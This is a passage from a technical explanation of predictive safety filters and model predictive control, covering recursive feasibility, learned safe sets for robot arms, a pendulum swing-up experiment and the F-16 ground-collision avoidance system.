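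At each step the filter receives the current state x and a proposed action a_prop. It searches for N actions a₀, …, a_{N−1} that make the distance ‖a₀ − a_prop‖ as small as possible, subject to four conditions:

- x₀ = x, so the plan starts where the system is now.
- xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, aᵢ) for i = 0, …, N − 1, so the planned states follow the model.
- xᵢ ∈ K₀ and aᵢ ∈ A for i = 0, …, N − 1, so every planned state is allowed and the hardware can deliver every planned action.
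- x_N ∈ Ω, so the plan ends in the *terminal safe set* Ω, a known set in which a known controller can keep the system safe indefinitely.

The filter applies a₀, discards the other actions and solves the problem again at the next step. If some valid plan begins with the proposed action, the smallest distance is zero and the filter leaves the action unchanged. Otherwise, the filter substitutes the nearest action that begins a valid plan.

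Only the plan's first action counts towards the distance. The remaining actions can be as harsh as the hardware permits, because they are a backup that the system normally never uses. A car could drive for hours under such a filter without making an emergency stop, even though every plan ended in one.

For the car, Ω can be the set of states in which it stands still in front of the wall. More generally, Wabersich and Zeilinger suggest regions around stable resting states, or sets that an expert on the system can vouch for. The basic version of their filter also requires each planned state-action pair to lie in a region where the model is accurate.

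### Why a solution now guarantees a solution later

*Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) gives the standard model predictive control proof of recursive feasibility for this filter. Suppose the problem has a solution now, with actions a₀, …, a_{N−1} and states x₀, …, x_N, and the filter applies a₀. The old plan then gives a plan for the next step.

1. **Drop the action just taken.** The system is now at x₁, where the plan said it would be. This line assumes that the model is exact and that nothing disturbs the system.
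2. **Shift the remaining actions forward.** Starting from x₁, the actions a₁, …, a_{N−1} lead through x₂, x₃ and so on to x_N. These states and actions met the constraints one step ago, and they still do if the constraints are fixed. An obstacle that moves into the path would break this line.
3. **Append one safe action.** The shifted plan is one action short. If Ω is control-invariant, some available action ã takes the system from x_N to another state in Ω. And since Ω contains only allowed states, x_N is acceptable as an intermediate state of the new plan.

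The sequence a₁, …, a_{N−1}, ã has N actions, meets every constraint and ends in Ω. The problem therefore has a solution at the next step and, by the same argument, at every later step.

This proof does not use the proposed action. *Predictive safety filter using system level synthesis* (Leeman, Köhler and colleagues, 2022) points out that feasibility does not depend on the quantity the filter minimises, so the guarantee holds whatever the controller proposes. The states for which the problem has a solution form a control-invariant set. The filter is therefore a one-step test on such a set, but nobody has to compute the set in advance.

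The proof shows that a solution exists, but the solver may not find it in time. With linear dynamics and flat-sided constraint sets, the task is a quadratic program, which solvers handle efficiently. With nonlinear dynamics, as Schoellig and colleagues note, it is a non-convex problem, in which a solver can get stuck at a poor answer or find none. Because the proof explicitly constructs a valid plan, the shifted plan, the solver can start from it, and the filter can carry it out if the solver fails.

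### Removing the terminal condition

Suppose a designer drops Ω and requires only that x_N be an allowed state. The car is 30 m from the wall, moving toward it at 10 m/s, and the controller proposes full acceleration, 5 m/s². With N = 2, the filter finds the plan "accelerate, then brake". After one second the car is 17.5 m from the wall at 15 m/s, and after two it is 5 m away at 10 m/s. Both states are allowed, so the filter accepts the acceleration.

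One second later the car is at 17.5 m and 15 m/s, and the filter needs a new two-step plan. Full braking brings the car to 5 m after one second and into the wall during the next, so no plan exists, even though one did at the previous step. Line 3 of the proof fails here because the old plan ended at 5 m and 10 m/s, an allowed state with no safe action to append.

The table shows the highest acceleration, in m/s², that the filter accepts at 30 m and 10 m/s. The correct value, from the exact kernel, is about 3.5.

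| Horizon N | Plan must end at rest | Plan must end in any allowed state |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −5 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Both columns give the right answer at N = 4. When the horizon is too short, the filter accepts fatal actions without the terminal condition but is only too cautious with it. At N = 2, the filter with the terminal condition requires full braking even though the car has 20 m to spare, because the car would still be moving after two seconds of anything weaker.

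The filter can be so cautious that it finds no plan even from a safe starting state. A car 100 m from the wall at 25 m/s needs only 62.5 m to stop, but it needs five seconds, so with N = 4 the problem has no solution. A longer horizon or a larger terminal set fixes this. *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems* (Didier and Zeilinger, 2024) notes that as the horizon goes to infinity, the set of states for which a plan exists approaches the viability kernel.

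### When the system may leave the terminal set

The 2018 filter requires only a controller that keeps the system in allowed states once it has reached Ω, even if the system later leaves Ω, so Ω does not need to be control-invariant.

The pendulum's terminal set is of this kind. It contains the states within 30° of hanging straight down and with a speed below 30° per second, and the terminal controller switches the motor off. Friction then brings the pendulum to rest well inside its limits. But a pendulum at 30° that is swinging outwards at 30° per second will be at 31.5° after one time step of 0.05 s, whatever the motor does. This is outside the terminal set, so line 3 of the proof fails and the problem can become infeasible.

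The remedy in Wabersich and Zeilinger is to keep using the last successful plan while it lasts. At each step, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Try to solve the problem with the full horizon N. If it has a solution, apply the first action and record the time.
2. If it has none, and the last success was j steps ago with j < N, solve the same problem with horizon N − j and apply the first action. A solution exists because the unused part of the old plan is one.
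3. If N steps have passed since the last success, the system has reached Ω. Hand over to the terminal controller.

During the second phase the filter still picks the action closest to the proposal, so it follows the old plan only as far as safety requires. It also retries the full-horizon problem at every step and returns to normal operation if it finds a solution. If that problem never becomes solvable again, the plans get shorter until the system is in Ω, where the terminal controller is guaranteed to satisfy the constraints. The constraints hold throughout, even though the original problem is not recursively feasible.

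### Planning with an uncertain model

The learner's model of the pendulum comes from data and is wrong at first, so the system does not land exactly on x₁ and line 1 of the proof fails. The full version of the filter therefore plans with the best estimate of the model and keeps a margin, a technique known as *constraint tightening*. Write each constraint as c(x) ≤ 1, where c might be the angle divided by its limit. The state planned i steps ahead must satisfy

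c(xᵢ) ≤ 1 − εᵢ, with ε₀ = 0 and εᵢ₊₁ = εᵢ + ε·ρ^(i/2).

The designer sets the size of the margins by choosing ε > 0. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, describes how well feedback can pull the system back towards a planned path. At each step, the bound on the remaining deviation shrinks to √ρ times its previous value. The same margins apply to the planned actions and to the terminal set.

The margins grow along the plan so that the shift still works. After one step, the state planned for position i + 1 moves to position i, where the required margin is smaller by ε·ρ^(i/2). Model error has also pushed the system slightly off the plan. Feedback multiplies this deviation by √ρ per step, so after i more steps it is about ρ^(i/2) times its initial size, the same factor as in the margin reduction. If the initial error is small enough compared with ε, the margin reduction covers the deviation at every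 position. The old plan, corrected by feedback, then meets all the constraints of the new problem with a horizon one step shorter, so the fallback algorithm can continue from there. The designer has to know that a suitable feedback law exists but doesn't have to write it down.

The filter also requires each planned state and action to lie where the predicted error is small, because a model fitted to data is reliable near that data and poor elsewhere. As the system collects more data, the reliable region grows and the filter permits a wider range of plans. The filter therefore doesn't need a single error bound for the whole state space, which would have to be large enough for the least explored region.

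The resulting theorem says that, if the problem has a solution at the start and the permitted error is small enough for the chosen ε,

Pr(all constraints hold at every step) ≥ p_S,

where p_S is a probability that the designer chooses. This covers the entire future, unlike the per-step tolerance in the five-state example. The difference lies in the source of the uncertainty. Here the system's behaviour is fixed but not fully known, and the error bounds must hold for all steps at once with probability p_S. If they do, the proof shows that the constraints hold with certainty. The filter bets once on its model, and the passing of time adds no new risk. Fresh random gusts at every step would need a different argument, unless they had a firm upper limit that the margins could absorb.

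The theorem guarantees that a small enough error exists for every ε, but the formula for that error contains constants that are hard to determine. Wabersich and Zeilinger therefore suggest simulating many random models and starting states, and reducing the permitted error until every run respects the constraints. This replaces part of the proof with a test on samples.

### Swinging up the pendulum

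The pendulum is a 0.15 kg mass on a 0.5 m rod, with friction and a motor that delivers at most 0.6 N m. It hangs straight down at 0° and stands upright at 180°. When the rod is horizontal, gravity exerts a torque of about 0.74 N m, so the motor is too weak to lift the mass directly. It must first swing the mass backwards to gain momentum. The angle must stay between −60° and 185°, which restricts the backswing and leaves only 5° beyond the upright position.

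The learner's crude policy applied full torque backwards until a switching time and full torque forwards afterwards. The learner adjusted only the switching time, by random search, to bring the pendulum close to 180° at the end of a 70-step (3.5-second) episode. Both halves of the policy can break the constraints. With the published parameters, half a second of full backward torque from rest takes the pendulum past −60°. The forward torque never stops, so a pendulum that reaches the top early will go over it.

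The model started with only a little data from around the hanging position. It predicted the next angle and speed from the first, third and fifth powers of the angle, speed and torque (nine terms in all), and gave a standard deviation for each prediction. The filter allowed plans only through states and actions where the two standard deviations added up to at most 0.02. After each episode, the researchers refitted the model with the new data.

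The filter planned 20 steps, or one second, ahead. Since the terminal set surrounds the hanging position, a full-length plan has to bring the pendulum back down within that second, even from near the top. The researchers chose the margins by simulation, with ε = 0.02 and ρ = 0.99. These values give ε₂₀ ≈ 0.38, so the last planned state has to lie within about 19° of hanging instead of 30°. With a horizon of 58 steps, the margin would exceed 1 and no terminal state would be left. A longer horizon enlarges the safe region when the model is exact, but can also shrink it when the model is uncertain.

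The pendulum reached the upright position after eight episodes, or about 30 seconds of motion, without violating any constraints on the way. The filter intervened less often as the model improved. The same learning policy violated the constraints when it ran without the filter.

The experiment demonstrates the mechanism better than it tests the probability. Wabersich and Zeilinger give no value of p_S for it. Their error bounds are one standard deviation wide, which covers only about 68% of cases if the error is normally distributed. The true equations contain the sine of the angle, which no combination of the nine terms reproduces exactly. Schoellig and colleagues warn that this kind of regression is overconfident when its terms do not fit the system, so the reported standard deviations may be too small.

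### Getting back after a failure

All these guarantees require that a plan exists at the start and that errors stay within the assumed bounds. An unexpectedly strong push can take the system to a state from which no plan exists, leaving the filter without an action to apply. Engineers usually soften the constraints, allowing violations but penalizing them, as in the car's barrier filter. Schoellig and colleagues note that in convex problems, a large enough linear penalty leaves the solution unchanged whenever a plan without violations exists.

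However, softening the constraints does not by itself ensure that the system returns to safety. Suppose the best plan breaks a constraint by some amount three steps from now. One step later, the shifted plan breaks it by the same amount two steps from now. The total violation has not decreased, and a new plan with the same total may put the violation three steps away again. This could repeat at every step, postponing the violation indefinitely.

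The 2021 paper by Wabersich and Zeilinger fixes this with two changes. The first is a small tightening of the constraints that grows along the plan. The state planned i steps ahead must stay at least Δᵢ inside its limit, where Δ₀ = 0 and Δᵢ increases with i. When a state moves from position i to i − 1 in the plan, its constraint loosens slightly, which ensures that any violation there shrinks. In the 2018 filter, the margins absorbed model errors instead.

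The second change allows the plan to end outside Ω. The designer supplies a barrier function for the terminal set that is positive outside Ω, the opposite of the sign convention used for the car. At every state in some region around Ω, an available action lowers this function, and appending that action to the plan brings its end closer to Ω.

Let ξᵢ be the amount by which the state planned i steps ahead violates its tightened constraint, and let ξ_N be the value of the terminal barrier function at the end of the plan, or zero if the plan ends in Ω. The *predictive control barrier function* is the smallest weighted total that any plan can achieve:

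H(x) = min (β·ξ_N + ‖ξ₀‖ + ‖ξ₁‖ + … + ‖ξ_{N−1}‖).

The limits on the actions stay hard because the motor can't physically exceed them. H is zero exactly where a plan without violations exists, and positive elsewhere. At each step, the filter first computes H and the violations that achieve it. It then looks for the action closest to the proposed one among plans whose violations are no larger than these. Where H is zero, the filter works like the ordinary one with slightly tighter constraints.

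For a large enough weight β, H is a control barrier function. When H is between zero and a certain threshold, the filter's action reduces it, and the system converges to the states with H = 0. The proof assumes that the model is exact and that nothing further disturbs the system during the recovery. The system may also keep violating constraints while it recovers, which is tolerable only if the violation is survivable. Recovery can therefore help a car that has strayed out of its lane, but not the car 39 m from the wall, which will crash.

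The paper tests the method in two simulations. The first is an unstable linear system with two state variables and a control input, all limited to the range from −1 to 1. With 20-step plans, the states with H = 0 covered almost the whole allowed square, so the extra tightening removed little of it. The paper also shows trajectories that start outside the square, on the edge of the region where the theorem applies, and all of them return to the safe set.

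The second simulation, which is closer to a real task, used a car travelling at about 5 m/s. The car had to stay within 2 m of a centre line and within 45° of the line's direction, with limits on steering and acceleration. The filter planned 2.5 seconds ahead, in 50 steps of 0.05 s. States at the 2 m limit had H = 0 only if the car was not pointing outwards, because a car at the limit and heading outwards is in a dead-end state. From the most extreme starting points in the region of guaranteed recovery, the car again returned to the safe set in every run shown.

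A designer can also use H during training to penalise a learning algorithm for proposing dangerous actions. H is more informative than a record of interventions because it changes continuously and measures the violations that lie ahead. The size of an intervention can jump when the state changes only slightly, and it is a poor measure of how much harm the proposed action would have done.

### Caution and computing time

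Designers can make a predictive filter less cautious by using more computation. Leeman and colleagues measured this trade-off on a simulated system with a position and a speed, similar to a spacecraft turning about one axis, under disturbances of limited size. Earlier robust filters correct deviations with a feedback law chosen in advance, which makes their margins larger than necessary. Leeman and colleagues optimise the feedback law together with each plan. They also built an *explicit* filter, which does all its optimisation in advance and stores a box-shaped safe set and a feedback law that returns the system to the box within N steps. While running, this filter applies the proposed action if it keeps the next state in the box under every possible disturbance, and otherwise applies the stored law.

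| Filter | Safe set | Mean time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback law fixed in advance | Much smaller than the largest possible | 4.8 ms |
| Feedback law optimised with each plan | Nearly the largest possible | 65.7 ms |
| Everything computed in advance | A simple box, smaller than with online optimisation | 0.031 ms |

The second filter also made smaller corrections to unsafe proposals than the first, but it took almost 14 times as long, which is too slow for a controller that acts every 50 ms, as the pendulum's does. The researchers ran unoptimised code on a laptop, so the ratios are more informative than the absolute times. A filter that tests one fixed backup policy, such as full braking, needs no search, but it misses every escape that requires a different policy.

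The filter's caution can also make control jerky. The objective compares only the current action with the current proposal, so nothing in the problem discourages large changes from one step to the next. Didier and Zeilinger observe that the filter's output is in general a discontinuous function of the state and that several actions can be equally close to the proposal. Near a discontinuity, a little sensor noise may make the applied action jump back and forth, which engineers call chattering.

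The discontinuity also makes it harder to speed up the filter with machine learning, because a smooth approximation of a function that jumps can be badly wrong near the jump. Didier and Zeilinger therefore approximate H, which is continuous. They aim to avoid the two optimisation problems that the 2021 method solves at every step. Their filter evaluates the approximation of H at the next state and accepts the proposed action if the value is low enough. Otherwise, it searches for a replacement, looking one step ahead instead of N.

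Since H is zero throughout the safe set, a small approximation error could make a safe state look unsafe and trigger needless interventions. Didier and Zeilinger extend the function so that it is negative inside the set, which leaves room for such errors. They tested their filter in simulation on a linear system and on miniature race cars, and they cite earlier demonstrations of safety filters on miniature race cars and on a legged robot that walked across stepping stones. The race-car filter used softened constraints to cope with unmodelled effects and sensor errors, but Didier and Zeilinger point out that such softening generally forfeits the theoretical guarantees once the system leaves its constraints. Their own guarantee also weakens as the error in H grows, because the system may end up further from the safe set.

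## A robot arm whose safe set is only approximately known

For the pendulum, a small region around the hanging position was a large enough terminal safe set. For a robot arm, the only states a designer knows for certain to be safe are the resting states, in which the arm holds still against gravity. As with the car, requiring every plan to end at rest makes the arm slow when the horizon is short. A larger set would let the arm move faster, but a six-joint arm has twelve state variables (six angles and six speeds), far too many for a grid. Researchers therefore fit a neural network to the viability kernel, and the learned set is always slightly wrong.

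A safety margin deals only with dead ends that the network mistakes for viable states. If the designer shrinks the learned set until it lies inside the kernel, the set no longer contains any dead ends. However, *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (Lunardi, Fontanari and colleagues, 2026) points out that a set inside the kernel need not be control-invariant, and the shift-and-append proof needs control invariance.

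### Inside the kernel but not control-invariant

The braking car shows the difference. Its kernel sets a speed limit of √(10d) m/s at d metres from the wall. Suppose a learned version of this limit is exact except between 20 and 25 m, where it gives 14 m/s instead of the true 14.1 to 15.8 m/s. Let S be the set of states within the learned limit. The learned limit is never above the true one, so S lies inside the kernel and every state in S has a safe continuation.

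Suppose a filter requires the next state to lie in S. The car is 60 m from the wall at 20 m/s and coasts for a second, which takes it to 40 m, still in S. From there, only full braking can prevent a crash, and one second of it takes the car to 22.5 m and 15 m/s. The learned limit at 22.5 m is 14 m/s, so the filter rejects full braking and every other action. If the car kept braking anyway, it would be back in S a second later, at 10 m and 10 m/s, and would stop at the wall.

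With longer plans, the same failure occurs from other states. At 87.5 m and 25 m/s, a filter with two-step plans lets the car coast for one step, because one second of full braking afterwards would bring it to 40 m and 20 m/s, which is inside S. After coasting, the car is at 62.5 m and 25 m/s. Its only safe two-step plan from there ends at 22.5 m and 15 m/s, which is outside S, so the planning problem has no solution.

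The trouble arises because a neural network's errors vary from place to place. If the learned limit were 10% too low at every distance, the car's set would still be control-invariant.

### Learning the edge of the kernel

La Rocca, Saveriano and Del Prete (2023), in *VBOC*, learn the same kind of speed limit for an arm. Their network takes the joint angles and the direction of motion, and returns the highest overall joint speed that is still viable. One number per pose and direction is enough because slowing down never makes a viable state unsafe. To prove this, La Rocca and colleagues replay the safe trajectory in slow motion. At a fraction s of the original speed, the motors must deliver the torque

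s²·u + (1 − s²)·g

at each point of the path, where u is the original torque and g is the torque that holds the arm still there. This is a weighted average of two torques within the motors' limits, so it is within the limits too. The argument assumes that the motors can hold the arm up in every pose.

Viability-boundary optimal control (VBOC) produces each training example by picking a random pose and direction, then using an optimiser to find the highest starting speed from which the arm can come to rest without breaking a constraint. The resulting state lies on the edge of the kernel because the arm could not stop safely from a slightly higher speed. The method assumes that a state is viable exactly when the arm can come to rest from it, which La Rocca and colleagues consider accurate for most robot arms.

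Other methods sample states throughout the space and use a solver to search for an escape from each. If the solver finds none, they label the state a dead end, although the solver may have missed an escape that exists. VBOC doesn't rely on solver failures to label states, and it samples only the edge of the safe set. On a simulated pendulum with three links, where joint speeds could reach 10 rad/s, its root-mean-square error was 0.18 rad/s. A competing method that chose its samples adaptively had an error of 0.37 rad/s after six hours, an accuracy that VBOC reached in under 30 minutes. The computation required still grows exponentially with the number of joints.

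The network sometimes overestimates the limit, so a controller that uses the network's output first multiplies it by 1 − α, where α is the safety margin. A large enough α puts S inside the kernel but does not make S control-invariant.

### A requirement that moves along the plan

A plan is safe if any one of its predicted states lies in S, because the arm can follow the plan to that state and has a safe continuation from there. *Receding-constraint model predictive control* makes use of this. Lunardi, La Rocca and colleagues (2023), in *Receding-Constraint Model Predictive Control using a Learned Approximate Control-Invariant Set*, would ideally require that at least one of the N predicted states lie in S, but numerical solvers cope badly with either-or conditions. Their controller therefore picks one state at a time:

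1. The first plan must end in S.
2. At the next step, the same requirement applies one position earlier in the plan. What remains of the old plan meets it, so a solution exists whether or not S is control-invariant.
3. A heavy penalty pushes the last state of the new plan towards S. Since this is only a penalty, it cannot make the problem unsolvable.
4. If the last state, or any other state after the required one, does land in S, the requirement jumps forward to it. It then starts moving back towards the present again.

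The scheme gets the car past the point where the two-step filter failed. When the car is at 62.5 m and 25 m/s, the requirement applies to the first predicted state, 40 m and 20 m/s, which is in S. The plan's last state is outside S and incurs a penalty. One second later, a new two-step plan ends at 10 m and 10 m/s, inside S, and the requirement moves forward.

To guarantee that this works, S needs a weaker form of control invariance. It is *K-step control-invariant* if, from every state in S, the system can be back in S after exactly K steps without leaving the allowed states in between. Ordinary control invariance is the case K = 1. In 2026 Lunardi and colleagues proved that the controller is recursively feasible if S is K-step control-invariant for some K no greater than N, provided that the first problem has a solution, the penalty is large enough and the model is exact. If the car has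 a top speed of 25 m/s, its faulty set is 3-step control-invariant, because three seconds of full braking bring the speed down to 10 m/s or less, where the learned limit's error no longer matters. K = 1 fails from 40 m and 20 m/s, and K = 2 fails from 62.5 m and 25 m/s. The theorem therefore covers plans of three or more steps, but not the two-step run above, which succeeded anyway.

The 2023 paper had claimed more, requiring only that each state in S could return within N steps, even if the number of steps differed between states. The 2026 paper corrects that claim. The old proof assumed that the required state stays the same as the requirement moves earlier in the plan, but each new plan may put a different state in that position. Suppose the required state needs two steps to return to S, but only one step of the plan remains after it. By the time two steps remain, the controller may have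 replaced it with a state that can return in one step but not in two. The plan's last state can then fall outside S every time.

*Parallel-Constraint Model Predictive Control* (Fontanari, Lunardi and colleagues, 2025) does not fix in advance which predicted state must lie in S. Its controller solves up to N problems at once, each requiring a different predicted state to lie in S, and applies the solution whose safe state is furthest ahead. The corrected condition for this version is weaker. For some r below N, every state that can reach S in r steps must also be able to reach it in some larger number of steps, up to N.

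Nobody can verify these conditions for a learned set, because computing such a set exactly is as hard as computing a control-invariant one. Lunardi and colleagues argue that an approximation is more likely to belong to one of the wider classes by chance. Their results fit this hypothesis, but they say they have not tested it thoroughly.

### Stopping when no new plan appears

If the time by which the arm must be back in S arrives and no plan has returned there, the controller needs a fallback. The pendulum's filter followed its last good plan into the terminal set and then switched the motor off. The arm has no such ready-made fallback, so its controller computes a stopping trajectory while the arm is moving.

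Let L + 1 be the number of time steps this computation takes. When the required state is that close, one processor starts computing a trajectory from it to rest. The arm meanwhile follows its last plan towards that state, and a second processor keeps looking for a normal plan. If the second processor finds one, the task continues. Otherwise the arm arrives at the required state and follows the stopping trajectory. Lunardi and colleagues call this a *safe abort*, and they show that the arm never violates a constraint if

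- from every state in S, the arm can come to rest within M steps without breaking a constraint,
- the solver always finds such a trajectory in the time available, and
- the model is exact.

This guarantee does not require any form of invariance. It covers safety but not recursive feasibility, because the normal planning problem may become infeasible. When that happens, the arm stops short of its target. It can then try again from rest, and in the 2026 simulations it sometimes finished the task that way.

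The first two conditions trade off against each other. A larger M permits a larger S and faster motion, but makes the stopping trajectory longer and slower to compute. *Towards safe and optimal flight* (2026) applies a similar abort manoeuvre to a multirotor drone, triggered by a counter when the last feasible plan runs out.

### Simulated arms and a real one

The 2023 study simulated a three-joint arm that had to move to within 0.05 radians of a joint limit, a target that is easy to overshoot. Each controller ran once from each of the same 100 random poses and planned 35 steps ahead, with each step lasting 5 ms. Where two figures appear, the first is for a safety margin of 2% and the second for 10%.

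| Condition on the plan | Completed | Aborted | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69 | no abort available | 31 |
| Penalty if the last state is outside S | 69 | no abort available | 31 |
| Same penalty, with safe abort | 70 | 11 / 22 | 19 / 8 |
| Last state must lie in S, with safe abort | 70 | 8 / 21 | 22 / 9 |
| Receding constraint, with safe abort | 77 | 18 / 20 | 5 / 3 |

The penalty alone, the usual remedy for an unreliable terminal set, prevented no failures. The abort prevented many, and the receding constraint prevented more and let the arm complete more tasks. The remaining failures show that the assumptions did not always hold. Raising the margin reduced these failures because S was then more likely to lie inside the kernel, which made stopping trajectories easier to find.

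The receding-constraint figures also depend on a faster computer than the researchers had. When that controller aborted, it had a single 5 ms step to compute the stopping trajectory, but the computation took up to 80 ms, and the simulation allowed the extra time. Fontanari and colleagues ran each controller 500 times on a similar task. The parallel version completed up to 21% more tasks than the receding one and failed up to 6% fewer, and four processor cores were enough for a significant improvement.

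The 2026 paper removes the timing problem by using a moderate M of 45 steps and running only one solver iteration per time step. It simulates the Unitree Z1, a commercial six-joint arm, with four joints moving. The hand had to reach a target close to a ball and the ground, starting from 400 random poses. Learning S took 600,000 samples and about ten hours on a 32-core machine.

With a 15-step horizon and no terminal condition, the arm hit something or exceeded a joint limit in almost 70% of runs. For horizons up to 30 steps, the three controllers with a safe abort failed less often than the penalty-only controller. With a 45-step horizon and a margin above 30%, the receding-constraint controller failed in fewer than 2% of runs. The penalty-only controller lacked both the abort and the extra feasibility checks, so its higher failure rate does not measure the effect of the moving requirement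 alone.

The only controller that never failed was the one whose plans had to end at rest, which uses a small set that really is control-invariant. But its tracking cost was always more than 30% above that of the best trajectory found by optimising the whole run at once, and the gap grew quickly as the horizon shrank. With 45-step plans, the controllers that used the learned set had tracking costs about 15 to 18% above that of the same best trajectory.

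The implementation also departs from the theory. A single solver iteration may leave constraints slightly violated. The controller checks the obstacles and joint limits after each iteration but does not check membership in S, because strict checking caused many needless aborts.

Lunardi and colleagues also report the first hardware test of the receding-constraint controller, on a Z1 with all six joints. Learning S in twelve dimensions was impractical, so their method can learn it for some of the joints and require the others to be at rest in a fixed pose at the state that must lie in S. This brings back some of the caution of requiring the arm to end at rest, but only for the joints left out of the learned set.

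### Other conditions on the end of the plan

*Safe and Performant Deployment of Autonomous Systems via Model Predictive Control* still requires the last state of the plan to lie in a set, but uses a different set. The safety value of that state must be non-negative, which puts the state in the viability kernel. If the value function is exact, this is the least restrictive safe terminal condition, and the problem has a solution from every viable state, however short the plan.

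To illustrate the difference with the braking car, the table lists the highest acceleration, in m/s², that a filter accepts at 30 m and 10 m/s under three terminal conditions. The middle column uses the uniformly lowered speed limit, which keeps the car's set control-invariant.

| Horizon N | End at rest | End within a speed limit 10% too low | End in the exact kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no plan | 2.3 | 3.5 |
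| 2 | −5 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

In the paper's simulation of a steerable car with four state variables, a grid of 3.75 million points was fine enough to approximate the value function well. With the value constraint, the controller succeeded in 100%, 100% and 99% of runs at horizons of 10, 20 and 40 steps, compared with 80%, 90% and 98% without it. For a six-joint Kuka arm, the researchers had to learn the value function, and they claim no formal guarantee. The controller succeeded from 11 of 15 starting states with the constraint and 3 of 15 without it. A learned value function can be too high or too low, so the set it defines may contain dead ends and may not be invariant, and this controller has no abort to fall back on.

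*Cooptimizing Safety and Performance Using Safety Value-Constrained Model Predictive Control* (2026) later tested the idea on a physical seven-joint Flexiv arm carrying 6.8 kg of weights. The arm stayed safe in 80% of trials, compared with 30% under ordinary model predictive control and 40% under a safety filter.

A designer who has a small but truly control-invariant set can make the filter less restrictive by requiring only the last state of the plan to be in the set, as a predictive safety filter does. In *Maximal Controlled Invariant-MPC*, Dokania and Nakka (2026) compared this with an earlier method that keeps several predicted states inside the set. They sampled 10,000 positions around an obstacle for a simulated wheeled vehicle at a fixed speed and heading. The earlier method found a plan from 72% of the positions at every horizon. With the condition on the last state only, the share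 rose from 74% with 2-step plans to 84% with 21-step plans. In a second case, with a faster vehicle that was also turning, the share was 44% with the earlier method and rose from 48% to 80% with the last-state condition.

Some terminal conditions allow a proof of recursive feasibility without an invariant set. Dokania and Nakka describe one by Katriniok and colleagues, who use a "quasi-barrier function" to constrain the last two predicted states together. The set this function defines need not be control-invariant, but the pair of constraints ensures recursive feasibility. Constraining two states can be more restrictive than constraining one. In Dokania and Nakka's example, an object is 0.1 units from a wall and approaching it at 0.7 units per step, and the terminal condition requires a distance of at least 0.2. With two-step plans, the paired condition applies to the very next state, which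 cannot be more than 0.15 from the wall even at full acceleration, so no plan exists. If the condition applies only to the last state, the object can be 0.125 from the wall after the first step and 0.875 after the second.

*Safe Adaptive-Sampling Control via Robust M-Step Hold Model Predictive Control* (2026) relaxes invariance differently, for a controller that holds each input constant for M steps. From any state in the terminal set, some held input must bring the system back to the set after M steps, whatever the disturbance. In between, the system may leave the terminal set but must stay in allowed states. The proof of recursive feasibility then works in blocks of M steps. Unlike the receding constraint, this proof also covers disturbances, but it excludes terminal sets that the system could re-enter only by varying its input.

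All these proofs still require someone to establish a property of the set in advance. *Safe-by-Design* (Olucak, de Oliveira and Cunis, 2025) builds that property into the approximation, using polynomials and an optimisation method that enforces invariance. *On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints* (2026) drops the terminal set and derives feasibility from the stability of the controlled system. This approach places conditions on the cost function, so it does not suit a filter that must accept proposals from any controller.

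## Aircraft and robots that test an escape manoeuvre first

Much of the trouble with the robot arm came from having to describe a large safe set and prove something about it. A designer can avoid both tasks by choosing one escape manoeuvre in advance and letting the controller act freely as long as that manoeuvre would still work. The United States Air Force has flown fighters with this kind of filter since 2014.

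### The ground-collision system on the F-16

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) stops pilots from flying a working aircraft into the ground, which can happen when they black out, become disoriented or concentrate too hard on a target. Such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024). The system uses GPS and a stored terrain map. It scans the terrain around the aircraft's current and projected position and starts an automatic recovery at the last instant, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology*. The recovery is a fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls until its wings are level, then pulls up.

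*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in May 2016 during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor radioed three times for him to recover, but he did not respond. At about the third call, the aircraft's safety system took over, rolled the aircraft level and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

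The system is designed to wait this long. According to Air Combat Command, one requirement is that it activate only when the aircraft would otherwise hit the ground. Fighter pilots often dive at the ground deliberately, and a filter that interrupted every steep dive would make the aircraft useless for much of its work.

A rough calculation shows how late an aircraft can start its escape manoeuvre. Suppose it is diving at 45° and 250 m/s over flat ground. It needs two seconds to roll level and then pulls up along a circular arc with an acceleration of 40 m/s², about four times gravity. It loses about 350 m of height during the roll and 460 m during the pull-up, so the manoeuvre works from 900 m but not from 800 m. The immediate check would accept any height above zero, including 800 m.

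The system therefore tests viability with only one policy. If the manoeuvre clears the terrain and leaves the aircraft able to continue flying safely, the present state lies in the viability kernel. If the manoeuvre fails, the state is a policy-relative dead end, but not necessarily a true one. For example, an aircraft might be too low to pull up over a ridge but still have room to turn into a valley.

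Before the system entered service, a test team flew it for 141 hours and triggered about 1,600 automatic recoveries, with a final flight over parts of Death Valley and the Sierra Nevada, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, from Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, lists 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Neither count is dated, so the second may be newer. The laboratory also says the system can prevent 98% of these F-16 deaths. The counts of saves can't confirm that figure, because they leave out the crashes that the system failed to prevent.

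The system depends on accurate predictions. If the aircraft's position or the map is wrong, the system tests the recovery against the wrong terrain. It also can't save an aircraft too badly damaged to fly the predicted manoeuvre. Other aircraft are not on the terrain map, so the Air Force has developed a separate system for collisions in the air. The system also protects only the aircraft that have it installed. After an F-16V disappeared off eastern Taiwan in January 2026, Taiwanese lawmakers pressed for faster installation, but Taipei Times' *F-16 collision avoidance upgrade to begin in July* (2026) reports that the whole fleet will not have it until the end of 2028. The Taiwanese air force said a computer failure could have caused that crash, in which case the system might not have saved the pilot.

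### Simulating the escape before accepting an action

The same idea works for any system with a usable model. The designer supplies a backup policy π_b and a terminal safe set Ω in which that policy can keep the system for ever. When a controller in state x proposes action a, the filter does the following:

1. It computes the next state, x′ = f(x, a).
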